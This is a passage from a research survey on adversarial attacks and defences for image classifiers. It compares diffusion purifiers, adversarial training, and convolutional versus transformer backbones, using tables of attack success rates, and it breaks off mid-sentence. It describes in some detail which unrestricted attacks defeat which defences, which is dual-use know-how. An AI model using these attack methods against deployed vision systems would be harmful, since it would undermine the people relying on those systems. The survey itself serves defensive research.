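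Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, list ImageNet accuracies for DiffPure that show the trade-off. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy rises from 40.6% at $t^* = 0.2$ to 48.2% at 0.3, then falls to 41.7% at 0.4. Clean accuracy at the same settings falls from 74.0% to 72.9% and then to 61.7%.

The best noise level, $t^*$, also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found the highest accuracy at 0.075 for L-infinity attacks, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv. This weakens the claim that a purifier needs no knowledge of the attack. The diffusion model needs none, but someone has to choose $t^*$, and a value tuned to faint pixel noise is too low for warping.

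### Guiding the denoiser with the input

An obvious remedy is to add plenty of noise and then use the incoming image to steer the denoising, so that the object survives. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) presents this as the motive for GDMP, the method of *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Where ordinary denoising draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\Sigma_\theta$, GDMP shifts the mean:

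$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta - s\,\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_{adv,t}),\; \Sigma_\theta\big).$$

$D$ is a distance, $x_{adv,t}$ is the incoming image with a matching amount of noise added, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. GDMP repeats the whole procedure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes one setting in which GDMP runs it four times, with 36 noising and 36 denoising steps each time.

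The drawback of guidance is that it pulls the purified image towards the input, which the attacker has altered. In GDMP's own test on CIFAR-10, guidance raised robust accuracy from 88.7% to 90.1%, but the attacker had access only to the classifier. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that when Lee and Kim let the attacker differentiate through a shortened version of the purifier, using no guidance worked better than any of three kinds of guidance. Nguyen and colleagues explain that guidance brings the image so close to the input that it restores the adversarial pattern.

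### Retraining the diffusion model on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that learned only from noised clean images and feeds it noised attacked ones. Li and colleagues think this mismatch is why it needs so much noise. Their purifier, ADBM, fine-tunes the model to start from a noised attacked image and arrive at the clean one. During training, the image at step $t$ is

$$x_t^d = x_t + c_t\,\epsilon_a, \qquad c_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

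Here $x_t$ is the clean picture with the usual noise. The second term adds the adversarial change $\epsilon_a$, which is at full strength at the noisiest step $T$ and falls to zero at $t=0$. The model learns to predict the random noise plus a share of the adversarial change, so that subtracting its prediction removes both.

Li and colleagues make $\epsilon_a$ by running three steps of PGD through the purifier and a fixed classifier. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training. Because ADBM needs an attack and a classifier to learn from, it loses part of the advantage of cleaning the input, but it worked about as well in front of classifiers it had not been tuned to.

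The CIFAR-10 comparison is useful for more than assessing ADBM. Li and colleagues attacked the purifiers with PGD and EOT, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, and attacked the adversarially trained model with AutoAttack. All figures are accuracies in per cent. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
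| L-infinity adversarial training with generated images | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Guided purification (GDMP) | 93.2 | 22.1 | 28.7 | 35.7 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

Adversarial training is much more accurate than cleaning against the attack it trained on, but much less accurate against others. An attacker who can choose the norm would pick L1 against adversarial training and reduce its accuracy to 8.5%, while ADBM's lowest accuracy under any attack tested is 47.7%. This is about the best white-box evidence that cleaning generalises, and it doesn't depend on the inflated early scores. Adding guidance to DiffPure lowers its accuracy under the L-infinity attack by about 20 points.

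ADBM is also fairly fast, needing only five denoising steps to produce the results in the table. With a single step, its average over the three attacks fell from 53.5% to 52.8%.

### Keeping only the low frequencies

Pei and colleagues also use guidance, but try to take it only from the parts of the image that the attacker has barely changed. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Low frequencies describe broad areas and high frequencies describe fine detail. In the attacks that Pei and colleagues examined, the damage to both amplitude and phase grew with frequency, whereas the noise used in ordinary purification disturbs all frequencies.

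Their method, FreqPure, therefore intervenes at every denoising step. It takes the model's current estimate of the clean picture, with amplitudes $A_{est}$, and overwrites the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the incoming image:

$$\hat A = (1-H)\,A_{est} + H\,A_{adv}.$$

The mask $H$ is 1 below a cut-off frequency and 0 above it. Attacks disturb phase a little even at low frequencies, so FreqPure keeps the estimate's low-frequency phase within a set range of the input's instead of copying it.

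The scores depend heavily on the attack used. Pei and colleagues report accuracies, in per cent, for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Lee and Kim's own purifier repeats the diffusion with gradually more noise.

| Attack | DiffPure | Lee and Kim | FreqPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA+EOT | 81.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| AutoAttack, version for random defences | 63.6 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
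| PGD with EOT | 56.8 | 55.8 | 59.4 |

FreqPure leads in every row, but its lead over DiffPure shrinks from 13.8 points under AutoAttack to 2.6 under PGD. Changing the attack changes each purifier's accuracy by roughly 25 to 33 points. The PGD figures may still be too high because the attacker's gradients come from a surrogate for the denoising process. Pei and colleagues concede that nobody can yet compute gradients through that process both accurately and quickly. On ImageNet, FreqPure reached 59.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 71.9% on clean images.

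### More noise, and a target near the input

Nguyen and colleagues go the other way and add much more noise than DiffPure does, both at the start and during denoising. To keep the object recognisable, their purifier NADD pulls the picture towards a target close to the input but deliberately not on it:

$$\bar x = x_a + r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{U}[\kappa_{min}, \kappa_{max}], \quad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

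The target lies in a random direction at a distance between $\kappa_{min}$ and $\kappa_{max}$, so the possible targets form a ring around the attacked image. Each denoising step becomes a weighted average,

$$\hat x_{t_i} = (1-w_i)\,\tilde x_{t_i} + w_i\,\bar x,$$

where $\tilde x_{t_i}$ is what the diffusion model alone would have produced. The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise clears and drops to zero for the last steps. That early stop, like the inner edge of the ring, is there to avoid GDMP's error of restoring the attack.

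NADD comes with a proof that the result lands in the ring, but the guarantee is much weaker for the inner edge than for the outer one. With suitable weights, the picture stays inside the outer edge with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof guarantees that the picture stays outside the inner edge with a probability of only about $1/(5N)$ for $N$ steps, or roughly 0.5% for 38 steps. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the ring keeps the attack out.

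Under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, NADD scored 44.2%, about two points more than the previous best purifier in its comparison. Nguyen and colleagues say this also beats the record for adversarial training, but that can be true only if larger backbones are excluded, since the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench score far higher. NADD's speed advantage is less debatable, as it cleans an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on one H100, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier with its eight runs. NADD also has few enough steps for an attacker to compute exact gradients, which makes its score easier to trust.

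### Changes of colour

Nie and colleagues write that DiffPure is slow and that it cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. Newer designs have largely solved the speed problem.

A rough calculation shows why colour is harder. At DiffPure's ImageNet setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66 per colour value. Averaged over a shirt of 2,500 pixels, this falls to about 1.3, so the noised picture still shows the shirt's colour almost exactly. If an attacker has lowered the red values of a bright red shirt by 200, the denoiser starts from a clearly maroon one. Maroon shirts are common in photographs, so moving the picture towards the natural distribution does not require making the shirt bright red again.

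Guidance makes purification less effective against an attack that changes the colour of a large region. FreqPure copies low-frequency content, which includes the region's average colour, from the attacked image on the assumption that the attacker left it alone. NADD and GDMP pull the result towards the attacked image as a whole. All three depend on the attacker having made only a small change, but an unrestricted attacker can make large ones.

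## Whether convolutional networks or transformers hold up better

Besides training on attacks or cleaning the input, a defender can choose a different backbone, mainly a convolutional network or a vision transformer. Researchers disagree about whether transformers are inherently more robust. The evidence mostly supports those who attribute any advantage to the training recipe (the optimiser, schedule and data augmentation) or to pretraining on more data. Against a white-box attacker, the choice of backbone matters little unless the network has also had adversarial training.

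### Early findings and the size of the attack

In 2021 several groups concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked the networks using PGD with very small L-infinity limits. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified under attack, including those it misclassified even without the attack.

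| Limit | ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 22.6 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| 0.3/255 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 86.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 97.9 |
| 1/255 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| 3/255 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100 |

The transformer does much better than the convolutional network at a perturbation limit of 0.3/255, about a thirteenth of the usual ImageNet limit, but its advantage almost disappears by 1/255. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, explains little of the gap at 0.3/255, since the transformer trained only on ImageNet does nearly as well as the pretrained one.

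Benz and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are vulnerable because they respond to a pattern wherever it appears. They trained small networks to tell a picture of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. The attack on the convolutional network covered the whole picture with stripes and needed an L2 change of only 12.6, compared with 27.8 for the transformer. Two pictures are weak evidence for a general explanation, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

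*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion with a perturbation limit of about 16/255. The paper tested seven ImageNet networks: three vision transformers, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pretrained on much more data. All seven had 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD. The fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack that takes a single step, would have given a misleading ranking, since the larger BiT model kept 60.9% accuracy under it and the best transformer kept 29.8%.

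The two results are compatible. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute a similar conflict, between the results of Mahmood and colleagues and those of another 2021 benchmark, to different attack budgets. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead of reporting it at a single budget. On such a curve, the transformer is more robust only to changes far smaller than those that defences are normally meant to withstand, and unrestricted attacks make much larger changes.

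### Matching the training

Many early comparisons set a large, heavily pretrained transformer against a smaller convolutional network, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of transformer failures. Training both in the same way makes the comparison fairer, but two studies that did so disagree. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found no advantage for transformers under attack once the convolutional networks were trained with the transformers' recipe. In *Robust ART* (2021), Tang, Gong and colleagues trained 49 architectures with aligned settings, and transformers took the top five places under AutoAttack.

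The studies also disagree about images that nobody has optimised against a model. The 2021 paper on transformers and CNNs attributes better results on unusual images to self-attention, whereas Tang and colleagues found convolutional networks stronger on natural noise. One likely reason for the disagreements is that the same training recipe can suit one kind of network and handicap the other. Transformers, for example, are prone to collapse during adversarial training unless the defender raises the learning rate gradually and varies the images carefully.

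Liu and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers, such as cutting the input into patches, but has no self-attention. The largest pretrained ConvNeXt and the largest pretrained ViT both averaged 57.4% across ten sets of unattacked images, most of them unusual in some way. Without the extra pretraining, ConvNeXt averaged 51.0%, higher than any transformer that also lacked it. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness.

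One of those ten sets, ImageNet-A, bears directly on unrestricted attacks. It consists of unmodified photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50, and Brown and colleagues' contest rules would count such photographs as adversarial examples. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports 28.1% accuracy for a vision transformer and 6.5% for a comparable BiT model, and credits self-attention, which favours shape. Liu and colleagues' figures don't fit that explanation well:

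| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 11.4 | 44.5 | 8.9 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 35.8 | 51.8 | 13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 36.6 | 54.6 | 12.2 |

Pretraining nearly quadruples the ViT's accuracy. The convolutional network leads in two of the three columns. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1%, but this is little evidence about convolution because the photographs were chosen to be hard for that network.

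The strongest evidence for transformers comes from adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found that it worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and Swin did best, with over 60% accuracy under attack at 4/255. They think that self-attention and Swin's layered design help the network concentrate on global features. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which uses four robust models with results from the same platform, lists different training recipes for them. The ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and an older optimiser, while the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin models had 300 passes through the data and stronger augmentation. These differences may explain much of the ResNet's lower robustness.

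Comparisons with ConvNeXt are closer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a ViT led ConvNeXt-B by 2.2 points after plain adversarial training and by 0.5 points when both were also trained on synthetic images. Convolutional networks can even come out ahead when a comparison doesn't control for training recipes. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran ten-step PGD at 4/255 against four adversarially trained models from three papers, using images that all four classified correctly. The attack fooled ConvNeXt-B on 14.2% of images, ResNet-50 on 32.2%, Swin-B on 32.4% and ViT-B on 42.0%.

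Theory has not settled which architecture is more robust either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes existing comparisons as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

### ImageNet-UA by backbone

Kaufmann and colleagues tested two pairs of networks on ImageNet-UA, the suite of eight attacks outside the pixel norms. The first pair, a ViT-base and a ConvNeXt-base, is fairly well matched. Both had L-infinity adversarial training at 4/255, and they have similar sizes, clean accuracies and accuracies under PGD, although their training recipes may have differed. The second pair is poorly matched and consists of larger networks without adversarial training. DINOv2 is a transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, while ConvNeXt-V2-large was pretrained differently and on a smaller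 scale. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | ViT-base, L-infinity training | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | DINOv2 ViT-large | ConvNeXt-V2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.8 | 76.1 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 52.6 | 39.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 26.3 | 23.8 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Wood | 47.2 | 47.9 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | 13.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
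| Kaleidoscope | 8.1 | 2.5 | 46.2 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | 11.9 | 9.7 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Snow | 27.1 | 30.2 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | 19.5 | 12.8 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| **UA2** | **25.8** | **22.3** | **27.7** | **19.2** |

In the matched pair, the transformer leads by 3.5 points, and the JPEG attack accounts for about half of that. Over the other seven attacks, the lead is 2.0 points, and ConvNeXt is slightly ahead on Wood and Snow. Differences among convolutional networks are much larger. A ResNet-50 with the same L-infinity training has a UA2 of 7.9%, 14.4 points below ConvNeXt-base, though it is a smaller network.

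The 8.5-point gap in the unmatched pair may not be due to the transformer architecture, because a similar gap appears between two versions of ConvNeXt, both of which are convolutional. At 198 million parameters, version 1 has a UA2 of 10.6% and version 2 has 19.1%. Version 2 adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer.

Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons account for 44% of the gap between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-large, but there is little evidence that transformers in general cope well with polygons. When Kaufmann and colleagues chose the polygons' settings at random instead of optimising them, a small ConvNeXt-V2 was 60.7% accurate and a small ViT was 47.7% accurate.

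The JPEG attack contributes another fifth, but that part is suspect. DINOv2's accuracy under PGD hardly depends on the budget, falling only from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255. A model that resists some attacks should do worse as they get stronger, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 does, falling from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. DINOv2's flat scores, like its collapse under AutoAttack's components, suggest that plain PGD failed to find adversarial images that exist. The JPEG attack uses the same kind of search to make fine changes all over the image, so DINOv2's score of 14.3% against it is probably inflated too.

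### Behind a diffusion purifier

The backbone could still matter when a separate step, such as purification, provides most of the defence. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attacked two ImageNet classifiers defended by DiffPure, using AutoAttack with corrected gradients at 4/255. Because DiffPure's output is random, they purified each of 256 test images eight times and measured both worst-case and majority-vote accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images classified correctly all eight times, and majority-vote accuracy is the share whose most frequent label is correct.

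| Classifier behind DiffPure | Worst-case accuracy under attack (%) | Majority-vote accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (convolutional) | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 21.09 | 32.81 |

The transformer, DeiT-S, does better than the convolutional network on both the worst-case and majority-vote measures, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The worst-case gap of 23 images is unlikely to be due to chance, but the majority-vote gap of eight images could easily be. DeiT-S thus seems to give more consistent answers across purifications but is not clearly better at the final vote. The two networks also differ in size and training, so even the larger gap is weak evidence about architecture. Both scored 0% by majority vote under an attack bounded by LPIPS instead of pixel distance.

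### How low transfer passes for robustness

Much of the transformers' reputation comes from transfer attacks. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer from a surrogate $C_i$ to a target $C_j$ on $m$ images that both classify correctly:

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\big],$$

where $A_{C_i}$ is an attack that uses only the surrogate. On ImageNet, images made on a BiT model fooled a large ViT 11.8% of the time. In the other direction the rate was 34.3%. A tester who saw only the 11.8% might conclude that the ViT was robust, yet a white-box attack fooled the same ViT every time.

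A target is robust only if no permitted version of $x_k$ fools it, but the transfer rate tests a single version, which the attacker chose without using the target. A low rate may mean that the target is robust or that the surrogate was a poor guide to it. Because the surrogate is so often a ResNet, the test also tends to favour networks unlike a ResNet.

Convolutional networks can also resist adversarial examples made against other models. Mahmood and colleagues found low transfer between BiT models and ordinary ResNets, although both are convolutional. In Kaufmann and colleagues' transfer test with the ImageNet-UA attacks, a small ConvNeXt-V2 kept 67.7% accuracy on images made against a ResNet-50 and 67.3% on images made against a small ViT. White-box versions of the attacks reduced its accuracy to 12.2%.

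The success of unrestricted attacks depends on the surrogate in the same way. Pan and colleagues tested nine attacks, including their own IDATA, on undefended networks, using several surrogates. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of images misclassified. DI-FGSM is a pixel-bounded attack designed to transfer, and VGG-19 is an older convolutional network. Mixer-B combines patches through fully connected layers, so it is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer.

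| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean images | 11.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | DI-FGSM | 75.8 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-50 | cAdv (recolouring) | 48.2 | 21.0 | 36.9 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ACA (diffusion) | 67.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 54.9 |
| ResNet-50 | IDATA (diffusion) | 78.8 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Mixer-B | IDATA (diffusion) | 51.5 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 45.7 |

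Against DI-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50, transformers look about four times as robust as VGG-19, but ConvNeXt, which is also a convolutional network, looks nearly as robust as the transformers. Diffusion attacks from the same surrogate fool all three modern networks more than half the time. Mixer-B is the fairest surrogate for comparing the two families because it belongs to neither. With IDATA images made on Mixer-B, the average is 52.9% over five convolutional networks and 53.9% over four transformers. For the other four diffusion attacks in the study, the two averages differ by at most about four points, and neither family is consistently ahead.

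Wang and colleagues show that the apparent robustness of an ordinary ViT-B at an L-infinity limit of 16/255 depends heavily on the attack and on the surrogate model used to make the images. PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B only 3.0% of the time. OPS, an attack that varies the input so that its images transfer better, raised this to 65.0% with the same surrogate. PGD reached 71.4% with an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, and OPS reached 92.8% with a ConvNeXt-B. Wang and colleagues prefer a limit of 4/255 because changes as large as 16/255 can damage a picture enough to cause errors by themselves. At 4/255, OPS images made on the ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B 8.2% of the time.

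Adversarial images do not always transfer between networks with the same architecture. With perturbations limited to 4/255, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, though a white-box attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded on 32.2% of images. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks share weaknesses more because of similar defences than because of similar architectures. To compare targets of unequal strength, they divide each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. Among the adversarially trained models, the ratio for attacks on ConvNeXt-B is 10% from ResNet-50, 11% from ViT-B and 15% from Swin-B, so ResNet-50 is the least useful surrogate even though it is also a convolutional network. The absolute transfer rates are small, averaging 5.8%, and the weakness that classifiers share is so far modest.

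Low transfer between architectures can still help a defender. Mahmood and colleagues combined a ViT and a BiT model in an ensemble that resisted black-box attackers very well without losing clean accuracy, but a white-box attack that blended the gradients of both members defeated it. The black-box protection works only if images that fool one kind of network rarely fool the other, and images made with a better surrogate often fool both. The OPS images made on ConvNeXt-B also fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 97.2% of the time and an ordinary Swin-B 96.6%.

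## How the defences fare against the same unrestricted attacks

Researchers have mostly tested adversarial training, input cleaning and stronger backbones separately, each against attacks chosen by its proponents. A fair comparison would test every defence on the same attacked images. Jiang, Chen and colleagues came closest to this in the paper that introduced the APA attack, where they ran nine unrestricted attacks against twelve defended classifiers.

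None of the twelve defended classifiers held up well. The strongest attack was APA-GC, a version of APA that computes its gradient through the denoising steps instead of using ACA's constant. Eleven of the classifiers misclassified between 71% and 76% of its images, and the twelfth, a vision transformer with modern adversarial training, misclassified 42%. Nine undefended networks averaged 75%. Defences had also done little against ACA. Chen, Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, reported that it beat earlier attacks by an average of 13.3 to 50.4 points on undefended models and 16.8 to 48.0 points on defended ones.

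### The same pictures with and without a defence

Jiang and colleagues made all the images for this test on an ordinary ViT-B, with no knowledge of the target or its defence. The fairest comparison is on Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, because they tested it with and without adversarial training. They also put JPEG compression and DiffPure in front of the adversarially trained version. The last column of the table shows the transformer, ViT-B-CvSt. The figures are percentages of images misclassified.

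| Attack | Inception-v3, undefended | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | The same, with JPEG | The same, with DiffPure | ViT-B-CvSt, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| SAE (one colour shift everywhere) | 26.9 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| ColorFool (recolours regions) | 13.9 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| NCF (borrows colours from photographs) | 25.3 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 39.6 | 35.8 |
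| tAdv (texture) | 22.8 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 |
| DiffPGD-MI (pixel attack redrawn by a diffusion model) | 40.9 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 27.4 | 19.7 |
| APA-GC (diffusion) | 74.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 42.1 |

Adversarial training helped Inception-v3 by 5 to 9 points against tAdv and DiffPGD-MI, whose changes are mostly fine patterns. It made almost no difference against the recolouring attacks or APA-GC. However, this is a weak version of the defence, because the network was trained on single-step attack images, many of them made on other networks. Current methods run PGD on the network being trained.

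JPEG compression had no measurable effect on any attack in the table. It did reduce errors from 19.9% to 11.1% against cAdv, which recolours images through a colourisation network. DiffPure lowered errors only for DiffPGD-MI and, slightly, for APA-GC. It raised them by 12 to 16 points for the three recolouring attacks, more than the 8.6 points it added on clean images.

The table leaves out three defences from around 2017 and 2018 that Jiang and colleagues also tested: a denoising network, random resizing and padding, and a competition entry. Jiang and colleagues say all three ran on the adversarially trained Inception-v3, but the defences probably ran with stronger networks. Only 1.2% to 3.2% of clean images were misclassified with these defences, compared with 6.8% for that network alone, and a denoiser is unlikely to improve clean accuracy that much.

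Two other defended models are ResNet-50s trained to rely less on texture. One, Shape-ResNet, did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. It was fooled by 49.6% of SAE images and 75.5% of APA-GC images, compared with 49.7% and 75.4% for the ordinary model. The other, trained to be less biased towards either shape or texture, reduced SAE's success rate to 35.1% but APA-GC's only to 72.4%.

### Results from four papers

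Three other papers add attacks and defences that Jiang and colleagues did not test. Pan and colleagues tested their diffusion attack IDATA and eight other attacks against adversarially trained Inception models and purifiers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues queried four adversarially trained models directly. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that blurs an image and then restores its detail, and tests it on images from AdvDiff and DiffAttack.

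In the table, the success rate is the percentage of all attacked images that the defended model misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Where a paper reports accuracy instead, the table shows 100 minus that figure. Pan and colleagues report how much each purifier lowers the success rate, so the table subtracts that drop from the success rate without the purifier.

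| Attack | Defence | Backbone | What the attacker knew | Success rate (%) | Errors without attack (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | none | Inception-v3 | another model | 58.8 | 4.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ACA | adversarial training | Inception-v3 | another model | 59.8 | 6.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ACA | adversarial training and JPEG | Inception-v3 | another model | 59.7 | 6.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
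| ACA | adversarial training and DiffPure | Inception-v3 | another model | 63.7 | 15.4 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ACA | adversarial training | ViT-B-CvSt | another model | 51.1 | 8.4 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ACA | adversarial training | Inception-v3 | another model | 63.8 | not given | Pan and colleagues |
| IDATA | adversarial training | Inception-v3 | another model | 65.6 | not given | Pan and colleagues |
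| ACA | DiffPure | Mixer-B | the classifier, not the purifier | 76.7 | not given | Pan and colleagues |
| DiffAttack | DiffPure | Mixer-B | the classifier, not the purifier | 69.2 | not given | Pan and colleagues |
| IDATA | DiffPure | Mixer-B | the classifier, not the purifier | 89.6 | not given | Pan and colleagues |
| ACA | adversarial training | Inception-v3 | other models (average of nine) | 67.4 | 20.6 | Chen, Cheng and colleagues |
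| Query attack, 720 queries | adversarial training | Inception-v3 | the defended model's output probabilities | 91.9 | 20.6 | Chen, Cheng and colleagues |
| DiffAttack | DiffPure | ResNet-50 | apparently the classifier only | 40.9 | 31.8 | Dai, Wang and colleagues |
| DiffAttack | blurring and restoration | ResNet-50 | apparently the classifier only | 34.5 | 24.7 | Dai, Wang and colleagues |
| AdvDiff | DiffPure | ResNet-50 | apparently the classifier only | 75.2 | 8.5 | Dai, Wang and colleagues |
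| AdvDiff | blurring and restoration | ResNet-50 | apparently the classifier only | 57.8 | 2.2 | Dai, Wang and colleagues |

Results can be compared safely only within one paper, for the same attack and backbone. Even the error rates on clean images differ between papers. Jiang and colleagues report 6.8%, while Chen, Cheng and colleagues report 20.6% for the same 1,000 photographs and a model with the same name. Image size is a likely cause, since Inception networks normally take 299-by-299 images and some attack papers shrink all images to 224 by 224. The ACA figures for this model also come from different surrogates, although they look consistent at 59.8%, 63.8% and 67.4%.

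Purifier rows from different papers are even less comparable. Pan and colleagues put DiffPure in front of the same classifier they had used to make the adversarial images, whereas Jiang and colleagues put it in front of a network that the attacker had never used. The "errors without attack" in the AdvDiff rows were measured on generated images, which the classifier gets right much more often than the ordinary photographs in the DiffAttack rows.

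The published results also seem to conflict on whether DiffPure removes DiffAttack's changes. In Dai, Wang and colleagues' test, the error rate after purification was only 9 points higher than for clean images. In Pan and colleagues' test, DiffPure lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.1% to 69.2%. The two tests used different classifiers and photographs, and possibly different attack strengths and purifier settings, so neither figure can be taken as DiffAttack's general success rate against DiffPure.

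### Adversarial training covers the wrong changes

Recolouring a shirt goes far beyond the pixel changes that adversarial training covers, and the training objective does not determine how the network responds to such large changes. Adversarial training should help most against attacks that rely on fine patterns and least against attacks that recolour whole regions.

ViT-B-CvSt had less than half the average error rate of nine undefended networks under DiffPGD-MI (19.7% versus 44.1%) and tAdv (11.3% versus 24.5%). Its error rate was also lower under APA-GC (42.1% versus 74.8%), but about the same under NCF (35.8% versus 35.4%) and higher under SAE (38.9% versus 36.2%) and ColorFool (31.2% versus 23.7%).

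ACA fooled ViT-B-CvSt more often than APA-GC did, although APA-GC was far stronger against every other defended model. In a separate measurement with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.37 from the originals, compared with 0.23 for APA-GC's. These smaller changes may make APA-GC's images easier to resist for a model trained like ViT-B-CvSt.

Adversarial training may make a network more sensitive to colour. An undefended Swin-B misclassified 8.9% of the ColorFool images, 19.9% of the SAE images and 20.0% of the NCF images, far fewer than the adversarially trained ViT-B-CvSt. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail might rely more on broad areas of colour. But the two networks differ in architecture and training, so this needs to be tested on a matched pair.

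Results from Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the older form of adversarial training gives almost no protection against the strongest diffusion attacks. Their eleven undefended models averaged 89.4% accuracy on clean images and 17.7% under APA-GC, so they kept 20% of their accuracy. The four adversarially trained models fell from 83.2% to 16.5%, also keeping 20%. Under ACA, both groups kept 43%. The groups differed clearly only under DiffAttack, where the undefended models kept 44% and the adversarially trained models kept 53%.

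### Preprocessing keeps colour and shape

Simple preprocessing works by discarding information that a person doesn't need, mostly fine detail, but recolouring a shirt leaves its fine detail unchanged. JPEG compression stores the average colour of each 8-by-8 block fairly accurately, because viewers would notice errors in it, so the attacker's new colour survives compression. Rounding to eight colour levels doesn't help either, because a red value of 230 is rounded to the highest level and a value of 30 to the lowest.

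Warped outlines and invented objects also survive compression and rounding, which remove only smaller changes. Rounding can even help the attack succeed, because it harms the classifier more than it weakens the attack. In Jiang and colleagues' test, rounding raised the error rate on clean images from 6.8% to 17.6% and SAE's success rate from 25.7% to 43.5%.

### Blurring and restoring the image

Dai, Wang and colleagues designed their defence to handle unrestricted attacks. They argue that both unrestricted and bounded adversarial examples tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change to the pixels can restore the correct label. As evidence, they report that just converting AutoAttack's images to whole-number colour values made about 38% of them harmless.

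The first step, which they call adversarial anti-aliasing, replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours and leaves out the pixel itself. For ImageNet, the neighbourhood is three pixels high and five wide, applied to each colour channel separately:

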